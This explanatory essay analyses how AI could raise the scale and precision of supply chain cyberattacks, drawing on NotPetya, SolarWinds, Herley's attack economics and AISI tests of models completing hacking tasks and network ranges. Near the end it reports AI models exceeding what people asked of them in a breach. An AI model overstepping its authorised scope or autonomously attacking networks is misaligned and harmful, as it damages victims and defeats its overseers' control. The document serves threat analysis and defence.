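# AI-automated attacks on connected supply chains: scale, precision and the balance between attackers and defenders

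## What a connected supply chain is and how a failure spreads through it

A supply chain is the set of firms that take part in producing, delivering and selling a particular product. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes retailers, distributors, transporters, storage facilities and suppliers. In a connected supply chain, these firms depend on one another through shared software, data links, remote access or deliveries, so a failure at one can reach the others.

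A supply chain attack exploits that dependence by reaching its victims through a supplier they trust. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) studies seven such incidents in trades from retail to energy, and describes how misplaced trust in a third party lets an attacker get past the defences a firm has built around its own network. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work that used to take skilled people. That may let an attacker reach more targets with the same money and staff, or fit each attack more closely to its target. AI may also help defenders, and whether it helps them more than it helps attackers is disputed.

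### From the pea field to the freezer cabinet

A bag of frozen peas passes through several firms before it reaches a shop. A grower harvests the peas and a lorry rushes them to a factory, because they lose quality within hours. The factory washes, blanches, freezes and bags them. A cold store keeps the bags, perhaps for months, until a haulier takes a pallet to a supermarket's depot and another lorry takes a few cases to the shop. These firms depend on others, such as the maker of the printed plastic film, the company that services the freezing tunnel, and the software house whose program prints the pallet labels.

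All of them use information technology (IT), the office computers that handle orders, invoices, wages and stock lists. The factory and the cold store also use operational technology (OT), computers that monitor or control physical processes. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and conveyors. In the freezing tunnel, a sensor measures the air temperature. The PLC compares the reading with the temperature set by an engineer and signals a valve or motor to correct any difference. This loop repeats for as long as the tunnel runs, mostly with nobody watching.

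The industrial internet of things (IIoT) consists of industrial sensors, machines and controllers that exchange data over networks. A thermometer in the haulier's trailer might report to an online service that the cold store and the supermarket both consult, so that either can refuse a load that has thawed. Commands can also travel in the other direction. In its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, NIST describes a common arrangement in which business applications send instructions to the machines through a shared platform.

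OT used to be hard to reach from outside because it was isolated and ran on its own protocols and specialised hardware. Most of that isolation disappeared when owners linked it to their corporate networks, fitted standard computers and operating systems, and allowed remote access. OT is also replaced less often than office equipment. NIST estimates that office components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, sometimes longer, and many older systems have no encryption or password protection. Software updates take longer to install than in an office, because a factory has to test each one and plan the stoppage days or weeks ahead. A frozen-pea plant, for example, is unlikely to stop its freezing tunnel for an update during the harvest.

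### How trouble passes from firm to firm

Failure spreads fastest through shared software. Suppose the factory, the cold store and the haulier all use the same stock-control program. A faulty or malicious update from its maker reaches all of them at about the same time, along with thousands of firms in unrelated trades. The factory can no longer tell which pallets hold which peas, the cold store can't find the pallets, and the haulier has no delivery list. The failure came to each firm from the software maker, so a firm that looks only at its direct trading partners will not see it coming. The firms were not careless, since installing updates promptly is standard good practice.

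An attack through a supplier's remote access to its customers' systems reaches fewer firms but can go deeper into each. The company that built the freezing tunnel keeps a remote connection to its controllers so that its engineers can diagnose faults without driving to the factory. The factory can't easily do without this connection, because support for operational technology (OT) usually comes from a single vendor, as NIST points out. An intruder in the engineers' network may gain access to every plant they look after, and could then change temperatures, speeds and alarms. Precautions can also delay repairs, because a factory that hears of a break-in at its supplier will cut the connection and must then wait for an engineer to arrive when the tunnel fails.

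An attack that comes in through a supplier can leave shops short of stock without touching any machinery. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *The Growing Cyber Risk to Supply Chains* describes an attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer that began through a vendor and used ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. The retailer had to suspend its online operations, and its shops ran short of stock.

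A failure can also spread between companies whose computers aren't connected, if one depends on the other's deliveries. If the film maker's computers fail, the pea factory stops when it runs out of film, however good its own security. These failures spread more slowly than those that travel over a network, and spare stock or a second supplier can absorb them for a while. In 2021, ransomware attacks halted JBS, a global beef processor, and Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States. Both stopped for several days, and *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), an article on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports long bottlenecks afterwards among the firms that relied on them.

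Almost everyone depends on the delivery of electricity. NIST works through a case that begins with a fault in the radio network that a grid's operators use to monitor their equipment. When they can no longer monitor the grid, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads, and the blackout reaches refineries, water treatment works and pipelines. It would also reach the cold store. The blackout can reach all of these sites even if they share no software with the radio network and their operators don't know it exists.

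### Three attacks from before modern AI

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software designed to damage one kind of installation. It interfered with the controllers of gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and the centrifuges failed while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Outside analysts put the loss at about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran never published a count. The software also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere but did almost nothing there, because it acted only on the equipment it was designed for. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, and neither government has acknowledged it. Stuxnet worried the operators of other plants because software alone had broken machinery and the people in the control room could not trust their instruments.

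The SolarWinds attack spread through a software update without breaking anything. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion lets large organisations monitor and manage their networks. Intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The report attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, but Russia has denied involvement. The intruders hid malicious code in an Orion update, which nearly 18,000 customers received, according to the company's estimate in GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

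Most of those customers seem to have suffered no further intrusion. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with three other agencies that January, said the intruders had gone on to exploit the systems of a "much smaller number" and judged their aim to be intelligence gathering. Six weeks later, the White House official Anne Neuberger counted at least nine government agencies and about 100 companies, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021), an Associated Press report. That is about one recipient in 165. The count is best read as a minimum because it dates from early in the investigation and leaves out any intrusions that had not been detected. Inside those networks, the intruders could read files and email. Everyone else still had to clean up, and CISA ordered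 federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products, which many of them used to monitor their networks.

NotPetya did far more visible harm. This malicious software spread on 27 June 2017 from an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used for their tax returns. It demanded payment like ransomware, but the attackers had built no way to unlock the files. The White House blamed the Russian military, called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and put the damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas in the billions of dollars. Liberty Street Economics repeats a common estimate of $10 billion in total.

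The NotPetya malware spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects what eight of them later reported. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and in the meantime moved about four fifths of its usual volume by hand. The gate system at its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey failed, and staff went back to using paper. Customers of FedEx's European subsidiary were still waiting for deliveries and invoices six weeks later. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines and lost about $670 million. The packaged food company Mondelez lost $180 million, including $84 million spent on examining and restoring its networks. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully joined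 its systems together.

NotPetya's damage spread through three kinds of connection. The malware entered firms through shared software, then moved through the internal networks that linked Ukrainian offices to their parent companies. The damage then reached firms whose computers still worked, because their shippers or suppliers had stopped operating.

### What NotPetya cost the customers

That last step is hard to measure because firms gain and lose money for many reasons in any year. Crosignani and colleagues, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for listed firms that NotPetya had hit directly, and found eight with usable records. They then used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. To isolate the attack's effect, they compared each customer's profits before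 and after it with the profits of similar firms that were not customers of the eight.

Their own illustration has two American makers of medical equipment, alike in size. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. Maersk has a subsidiary in Ukraine and NotPetya stops its ships; Evergreen has none there and carries on. Neither equipment maker chose its shipper with Ukrainian tax software in mind, so if the Maersk customer does worse afterwards, the attack is the likely reason. Spread over 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, the comparison becomes an equation:

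$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{Affected}_i) + \xi_i + \eta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the operating profit of firm $i$ in year $t$, divided by its assets. $\text{Post}_t$ equals one in 2017 and 2018 and zero before, and $\text{Affected}_i$ equals one for customers of the eight firms. The term $\xi_i$ removes differences between firms that don't change over time. The term $\eta_{jt}$ removes anything that affected the whole peer group $j$ that year, where a peer group is the firms of the same industry, country and size. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the error term, and $\beta$ is the effect of having a supplier that was hit.

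The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.013, which means that customers' profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what the median firm in the sample earned. The standard error is 0.006, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.5 points. The two groups' profits had moved together before 2017, as the method requires.

The dollar estimate is less reliable than the regression. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight firms reported, and they call this conservative. But the regression gives small and large customers equal weight, and the largest own nearly all the assets. A loss of 1.3 percent of all those assets would be more than $100 billion, ten times the usual estimate for the entire attack. Taking 1.3 percent of the customers' yearly operating profits,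 using the averages in the paper, does reproduce the published number. That is a much milder assumption, but it uses a different quantity from the one the regression measured. There is good evidence that the customers lost money, but the factor of four is closer to a rough guess.

Customers with only one to four suppliers in the attacked firm's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. A supermarket that buys frozen vegetables from six factories can cope with a stoppage at one of them, but a pea factory with a single supplier of packaging film can't cope if that supplier stops. In a conference discussion of the paper, Gofman (2020) pointed out that a cyberattack can also spread through credit between trading partners and through linked computer systems. The estimate does not separate these routes, but the lack of a measurable loss among customers with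 more suppliers suggests that missing deliveries were the cause.

The economists found no significant loss among the eight firms' suppliers or among their customers' own customers. The affected customers spent their cash reserves and drew on bank credit, at higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had taken on 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers than comparable firms, and during 2018 they began to drop the suppliers that had failed them. NotPetya left the banks able to lend, but Liberty Street Economics warns that another attack might not.

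The study covers only listed companies, most of them large. It leaves out private companies, hospitals, government agencies and every firm in Ukraine, the country the attackers meant to hurt. A small haulier without a credit line, for example, could have fared much worse and would not appear in the data.

### The stages of an attack, and an early account of AI's part in them

These operations took a great deal of skilled human work. Neuberger thought the SolarWinds intruders had needed months to plan and execute theirs. Dividing an attack into three broad stages helps show which parts of that work AI might take over. Gathering information means learning who the possible targets are and what they depend on. Choosing targets means deciding which are worth the effort. Carrying out the attack means getting into the chosen systems and causing the intended effect, whether theft, stoppage or damage.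 The stages can overlap. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, picked most of their real victims from the thousands of customers who had already installed the altered update.

The same division appears in *Cyber risk at the edge* (Radanliev, De Roure, Page and colleagues, 2020), an early article on AI in the supply chains of "Industry 4.0", a label for manufacturing and logistics built on networked machines and data. Near the start, it gives its subject as how AI could increase or decrease the precision and scale of attacks by automating those three stages. Most of the article, however, develops a roadmap for small and medium-sized firms to join such supply chains safely. The researchers reviewed 173 academic and industry papers, compared five industrial programmes from countries including Germany, Japan and Russia, and discussed their ideas with 20 experts from Cisco and Fujitsu. AI appears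 mainly as a means of predicting cyber risk. Software would learn from live data across the chain, warn of an attack before it came, and help systems recover afterwards.

Parts of Radanliev and colleagues' work hold up well. They criticised existing models for calculating each firm's risk in isolation and leaving out the infrastructure it shares with others. The losses suffered by customers of the firms NotPetya hit are a fair example of what such models miss. Radanliev and colleagues also noticed that none of the five programmes had a clear plan for recovering from an attack. They worried that more automation and tighter links between systems, including under their own proposal, would open new paths for cascading failures.

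The article mostly leaves out the attacker. It reports no test in which AI gathered information on a target, chose one or attacked it, so it has no figures for how many more victims an attacker could reach or how much labour automation would save. There was little to test in 2020, because no AI model of the time could complete a long task by itself with ordinary software tools. Experts reviewed the design of the defensive system, but nobody measured whether it could predict an attack.

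## What scale and precision mean, and why attackers have had to trade one for the other

Scale is the number of targets an attacker can attack with a given amount of money, time and staff. The number of victims may not reflect this capacity. A gang that broke into three firms may have had enough staff to attack thirty, and software that spreads by itself can reach thousands of firms that nobody set out to attack.

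Precision has two parts, fit and containment. Fit is how closely an attack matches its intended target, such as the target's equipment or the way its staff work. Containment is how far the effects stay within that target. An attack can have either without the other, though people often confuse them because a closely fitted attack may do nothing anywhere else. Software written for one company's network might still wreck its customers' networks. A generic fraud email isn't fitted to anyone, but it harms only the people who fall for it.

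### Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds compared

Stuxnet, the software that broke centrifuges at Natanz, was tailored to its target about as closely as an attack can be. The industrial security firm Langner studied the code for three years and found that its makers had aimed it at one target. The damage was confined to Natanz. However, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of why cyber operations tend to disappoint the states that mount them, Maschmeyer recounts that an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered the code after it had spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident. Developing an attack for this one target had taken five years.

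NotPetya spread through Ukrainian tax software, so it was better aimed at a country than at any one firm. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, puts 80 percent of the affected systems in Ukraine. Maschmeyer counts victims in 65 countries, including Rosneft, a Russian state-owned oil company. Maersk's head of security guessed that about 600 companies had suffered damage, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. Much of this spread was probably unintended, so the figures are better evidence of poor containment than of how many targets the attackers could have hit on purpose.

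Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received the altered update, but many never installed it or ran it on networks with no outside connection, according to the company's account in The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The company estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked, slightly below the US government's count. SecurityWeek noted that early reports had put the figure above 250. The intruders tailored the attack late, by working individually on the few networks they cared about. They may have stopped at those few because they lacked staff or wanted to stay hidden.

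### Herley's two attackers

None of these attacks combined large scale with close fit. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley has an economic explanation for why that combination is rare. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, imagines two attackers with the same budget. Carl sends everybody the same thing, so his costs hardly rise when he doubles the number of people $N$ he attacks:

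$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

Herley calls such attacks scalable. Klara, by contrast, puts work into each person she attacks, so attacking twice as many people takes her twice as much work. Each attacker gains $N \times Y \times \bar V$, where $N$ is the number of people attacked, $Y$ is the share of them who succumb, and $\bar V$ is the average gain from each person who succumbs.

Herley cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If Carl ran that campaign and only broke even, it cost him $2,800. For the same money, Klara can spend one hour at the minimum wage on each of 386 people, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people as she does.

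Skill alone can't close that gap. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16 percent of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72 percent for a personalised one, or 4.5 times as many. Carl also has little reason to personalise, because a similar improvement in the spam campaign would have paid for itself only if personalising cost no more than a few thousandths of a cent per email.

Klara has to find victims who are worth more. Writing $n$ for her non-scalable attack and $s$ for Carl's scalable one, she matches his takings when

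$$\frac{Y_n}{Y_s} \;\ge\; \frac{N_s}{N_n} \times \frac{\bar V_s}{\bar V_n}$$

If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and each of Klara's victims is worth 1,000 times as much, she needs a success rate ten times his to earn as much. That is feasible only if a few targets hold most of the value and she can tell in advance which ones they are. She ignores everyone else, which is Herley's explanation for why most people who neglect their security come to no great harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also from Microsoft, gives an example. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

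Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, puts the underlying condition simply: an attacker after money needs an average gain greater than the cost. The average has to include the failures, and the cost has to include finding the target and turning access into money. For a single target, with a chance $p$ of success, a gain $G$ from success and a cost $c$, the attack is worth making only if

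$$p \times G > c$$

The same reasoning applies to software. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe attackers as either concentrating on one valuable target or attacking millions of low-value ones, and almost never doing both. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Having few users has therefore given software some protection. The program that prints a pea factory's pallet labels may be no better written than a popular operating system, but a criminal attacking it has had far fewer victims over whom to spread the cost.

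### What happens when the cost per target falls tenfold

Suppose there are 11,110 possible targets in four groups, and one attack in ten succeeds in every group. All the numbers are invented.

| Targets in the group | Gain from a success | Expected gain per attack | Worth attacking at a cost of 500? | Worth attacking at a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
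| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | No | No |

If each attack costs 500, 110 targets are worth attacking, and attacking them all costs 55,000. If automation cuts the cost to 50 per attack, 1,110 targets are worth attacking, for a total of 55,500. The attacker can then attack about ten times as many targets on almost the same budget, and each attack fits its target as well as before.

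Expected profit grows much less, from 145,000 to 244,500, and about half of that increase is money saved on the original 110 targets. Each of the thousand new targets adds only 50 to expected profit. The change is larger for victims, because the expected number of successful attacks rises from 11 to 111, and all the additional victims were previously too small to be worth attacking.

The tenfold rise depends on how the invented gains are distributed. If the number of targets with an expected gain above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$, then cutting the cost by a factor $k$ multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by $k^a$. In the table, $a$ is close to 1. If $a$ were 1/2, a tenfold saving would only about triple the number of targets, and if it were 2, the same saving would multiply them by a hundred. Herley's argument requires value to be concentrated, but it does not determine $a$.

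### The 2018 prediction

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would make the trade-off "less acute" because AI systems are commonly both efficient and scalable. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is scalable if adding computing power or more copies of the system gets more of the task done. Efficiency lowers the cost per target, and scalability lets an attacker add targets without finding and training another skilled person for every few.

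Herley uses "scalable" more strictly, for attacks whose cost grows more slowly than the number of targets. An AI model that studies each target separately still costs roughly twice as much for twice as many targets, so the attack is not scalable in his sense and remains the same kind as Klara's. It does become far cheaper, which was enough in the table.

Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to become more finely targeted and attackers to become "less discriminate in their choice of targets". These changes can easily happen together, because an attacker who needs little effort to tailor an approach to anyone has less reason to be choosy. Neither change would improve containment, since an attack perfectly tailored to each of a thousand firms could still spill over from every one of them to others.

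In 2018, the argument that AI could ease this trade-off was mostly theoretical. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, so they relied on demonstrations, such as a system from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tailored tweets. More recent estimates support the argument. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) calculates that AI can make fraudulent email up to 50 times as profitable. Carlini and colleagues found that some tailored attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but expected falling model prices to change that. Nobody has checked these researchers' calculations against criminals' financial records.

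### Limits that cheaper labour does not remove

An intruder who wants money still has to turn access into cash, which Herley describes as the hard part of the business. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they find them, and stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

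This limit can prevent a large saving elsewhere from increasing scale. In the worked example, suppose that 300 of the original cost of 500 per target went on preparing and carrying out the attack, and 200 on turning the result into money. If AI cuts the 300 to 30 but doesn't change the 200, the cost per target falls to 230. The same 110 targets are worth attacking as before, though the attacker makes more profit from them.

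However, Herley's evidence comes mainly from crimes against individuals. Ransomware victims pay the attacker directly, and Carlini and colleagues attribute ransomware's popularity to the high expected profit per victim and the low cost of collecting it. The limit is therefore probably weaker when the victims are companies, and it does not apply to a state that wants sabotage. Competition may matter more in the long run. Herley argues that mass production lowers the price of whatever attackers steal, and tailored attacks could have the same effect once many criminals can afford them. The gains in the table would then shrink along with the costs.

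Attackers also struggle to tell which targets are worth attacking. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and the attacker can afford only 20 attempts for each success. Herley shows that whatever trait the attacker looks for must then be 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If attacks become cheap enough that the attacker can afford 200 attempts per success, the required ratio falls to 50.

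The risk of getting caught also limits attackers, and it tends to grow with scale. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss. Maschmeyer similarly argues that in secret operations by states, every additional system an intruder enters is another chance of discovery, after which the victims can delete the malware and repair the flaw. If each victim had one chance in a thousand of exposing the whole operation, an intruder in 100 networks would stay hidden 90 percent of the time. The chance of staying hidden would fall to 37 percent in 1,000 networks and almost zero in 10,000. A spy may need secrecy for years, while a ransomware gang needs it only until it strikes, because it then announces itself anyway.

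Automated attacks have had a related weakness, which Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, sets out. Copies of the same attack usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, so sending a million of them achieves little more than sending one. AI could make each attempt different. Lohn's basic formula for the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

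$$L = 1 - (1 - p^{\,n})^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of independent attempts, $n$ is the number of defences and $p$ is the chance that any one defence fails. With ten weak defences, each failing 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about one chance in a thousand of success. Making a million times as many attempts raises that to near certainty, but by the same formula about 27 defences of the same quality would bring it back down.

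Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous, since a defence they have broken stays broken. But every attempt risks detection. Lohn considers a case with 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, where the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them would succeed undetected is less than 5 percent. Doubling the chance of noticing each attempt to 10 percent would cut this to about one in a hundred million.

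These results are encouraging for defenders, but they assume that defences fail independently and that a defender who notices an intruder repairs everything the intruder broke. The first assumption is doubtful for supply chain attacks. An update from a trusted supplier may pass several defences at once because the firm configured all of them to trust that supplier.

Some attackers also have to consider punishment. After NotPetya, the United States sanctioned the leaders of Russia's military intelligence service and later indicted six of its officers. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken this deterrent. They based this on a general argument about greater anonymity and had no cases to test it on.

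Lack of knowledge about the target can stop even an attacker with plenty of labour. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* stresses that Stuxnet's makers had to understand the plant's design and the physical process inside it, as well as computer code. AI can speed up the reading of an attacker's documents, but it cannot supply facts about a particular plant that those documents leave out. The number of targets also affects how much a mistake matters. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a model's errors spoil 10 percent of attempts, a criminal with many targets loses only 10 percent of the value. When there is only one target, a single error may reveal the whole operation.

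### Why a shared supplier makes effects harder to control

Maschmeyer argues that secret operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Intensity covers both the harm to each target and the number of targets. Other things being equal, an attacker who increases one tends to lose some of the others.

NotPetya is the main example of attackers losing control. Sandworm, a group attributed to Russian military intelligence, took only about six months to develop it. The attackers had chosen the supplier but not its customers, and they could hardly have mapped all the networks those customers were connected to. Investigators who examined the code concluded that its makers had underestimated how far it would spread.

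Later in 2017 the same group released BadRabbit, which shared much of NotPetya's code. This time the developers took about a year, removed the automatic spreading and made the damage reversible. The extra work limited the attack to roughly 200 targets, but about 65 percent of the victims were in Russia rather than in the country the group was trying to hurt. Maschmeyer judges that BadRabbit gained Russia nothing of strategic value.

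The comparison supports Maschmeyer's argument, though it comes from a study of only five operations in one conflict. Healey (2022) objected that the conclusion about limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that relies on secretly exploiting a system must face the trade-off. Both could be partly right, since an attacker may always have to give up some control for more speed, even if better tools allow more of both. AI might be such a tool, and "other things being equal" would then no longer describe the attacker's position.

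SolarWinds shows that attackers can enter many networks through a supplier and still control the effects. Its intruders had to decide separately what to do in each network they pursued, and that kind of labour is what kept Klara's numbers small. If AI greatly reduced that labour, a similar attacker could act selectively in many more of the networks that an update had opened, although each additional intrusion would raise the risk of discovery.

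Even then, the attacker would control only what happened inside the networks. Malware confined to a single packaging film manufacturer's machines would still harm the pea factory waiting for the film.

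## How much of an attack AI can carry out by itself

The SolarWinds intruders had to work on each network separately, which limited how many they could pursue. AI would raise that limit if it could do the same work with little human help. There are roughly four degrees of automation, which differ in how much human help the AI needs.

### Four degrees of automation

Software can spread by itself without AI. NotPetya moved from computer to computer with nobody steering it, and in that narrow sense it was fully automated. But its programmers had made every decision beforehand, so it could not devise a new approach for a network they hadn't anticipated, and it could not spare a Russian oil company.

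AI can also help a person write or read. A criminal might have a model polish a fraudulent email in a language he speaks badly, or summarise a pile of stolen documents, and then decide for himself what to do next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI this way in the last quarter of 2025 to get more done in deceiving people, writing malicious software and reconnaissance (gathering information about possible targets). This reduces the time a person has to spend on each target but doesn't eliminate it.

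An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human direction. A supervised agent may work for hours between human decisions, such as approving a risky move, correcting a mistake or calling off the attack. One person can then oversee several attacks at once, as long as the agents don't need constant correction.

An agent working alone is given only a goal. It chooses its own steps and tries something else when one fails, until it reaches the goal or runs out of money. A person usually still chooses the goal and pays for the computing, so "alone" refers only to the steps the agent takes after receiving the goal. Unlike NotPetya, such an agent can adapt to a network that nobody studied in advance. It could therefore do the work that limited Klara, Herley's targeted attacker, to a few hundred victims.

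A single attack can mix these degrees of autonomy. A person might break into the first network by hand and leave the rest to an agent, or an agent might work alone for a day before its operator checks on it.

### What "AI-powered" can mean

The label "AI-powered" fits all of these uses of AI because it means only that AI was part of the attack, whoever made the decisions. People sometimes apply it to things that weren't attacks. Researchers at New York University built ransomware that relied on an AI model, purely to show that it was possible. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts that the security firm ESET first mistook it for an active threat.

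Google's announcements show how unclear the word "autonomous" is. In September 2026 its threat analysts said they had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One espionage group with alleged links to China had tried, without success, to build a system that would do early intrusion work by itself. Ten weeks later Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived."

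*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a server running an AI system designed to attack organisations that had not yet installed a software update. The system could attempt these attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

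Google now places the threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to Mancini (2026) in *Google*, an article for The Hill. The AI at this stage is therefore a supervised agent, but the same announcement also described AI systems that study updates and prepare attacks "all without human involvement". Both descriptions can be accurate, because "Stage 5" describes the whole operation and the quoted phrase describes only part of the work. A reader who sees only the headline will probably think nobody was in charge.

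Google also used the announcement to promote its AI defence products, which may help explain why the headline was stronger than the findings, though it is no reason to doubt the findings themselves. One known case of AI agents acting without direction is the July 2026 breach of the AI start-up Hugging Face, which Mancini mentions. OpenAI's models went beyond what people had asked of them, and no human attacker was behind the breach.

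### How long a task a model can finish

Controlled tests show more clearly how much a model can do by itself, because the testers know exactly what help it had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run the most informative public series of these tests. One of its measures is task length, defined as the time a human expert would need to complete the task.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of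 the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. If the length starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9, so the revision roughly doubled the expected growth per year.

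The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI does software work in general. The agreement between two sets of tasks supports the estimate, but the two organisations tested many of the same models, so any quirk in those models would affect both results.

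Two newer models beat both trends by so much that AISI could not measure the margin, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five. At the February pace, going from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour ones should take about 23 months, but Sonnet 4.5 came out only about half a year before Mythos Preview. This comparison is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at these tasks at the time.

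AISI's figures understate what the models can do in one respect. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that no task length can be calculated. On the other hand, the human times for the longest tasks are based on very few measurements, and an isolated puzzle tests only some of the skills an intruder needs, so a model that solves a 12-hour puzzle might still fail to navigate a network.

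### From single tasks to whole networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers measure attack or defence skills. On AISI's ranges, a model must carry out a plan over many steps and recover when something goes wrong, without human help.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
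| The Last Ones | The same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A site with industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | The same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company IT network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
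| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a test with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

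A small gain in reliability makes a large difference over so many steps. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability $q$ and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then

$$q^{32}$$

A model needs a per-step success rate of $q = 0.963$ to finish 30 percent of the time and $q = 0.984$ to finish 60 percent of the time. Cutting failures from 3.7 to 1.6 percent per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. This is only a sketch, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others. Still, it predicts that a model that finishes 30 percent of the time will complete about 18 steps on average, not far from the 22 that AISI recorded. It also helps explain why models went from never finishing the range to finishing it regularly within months.

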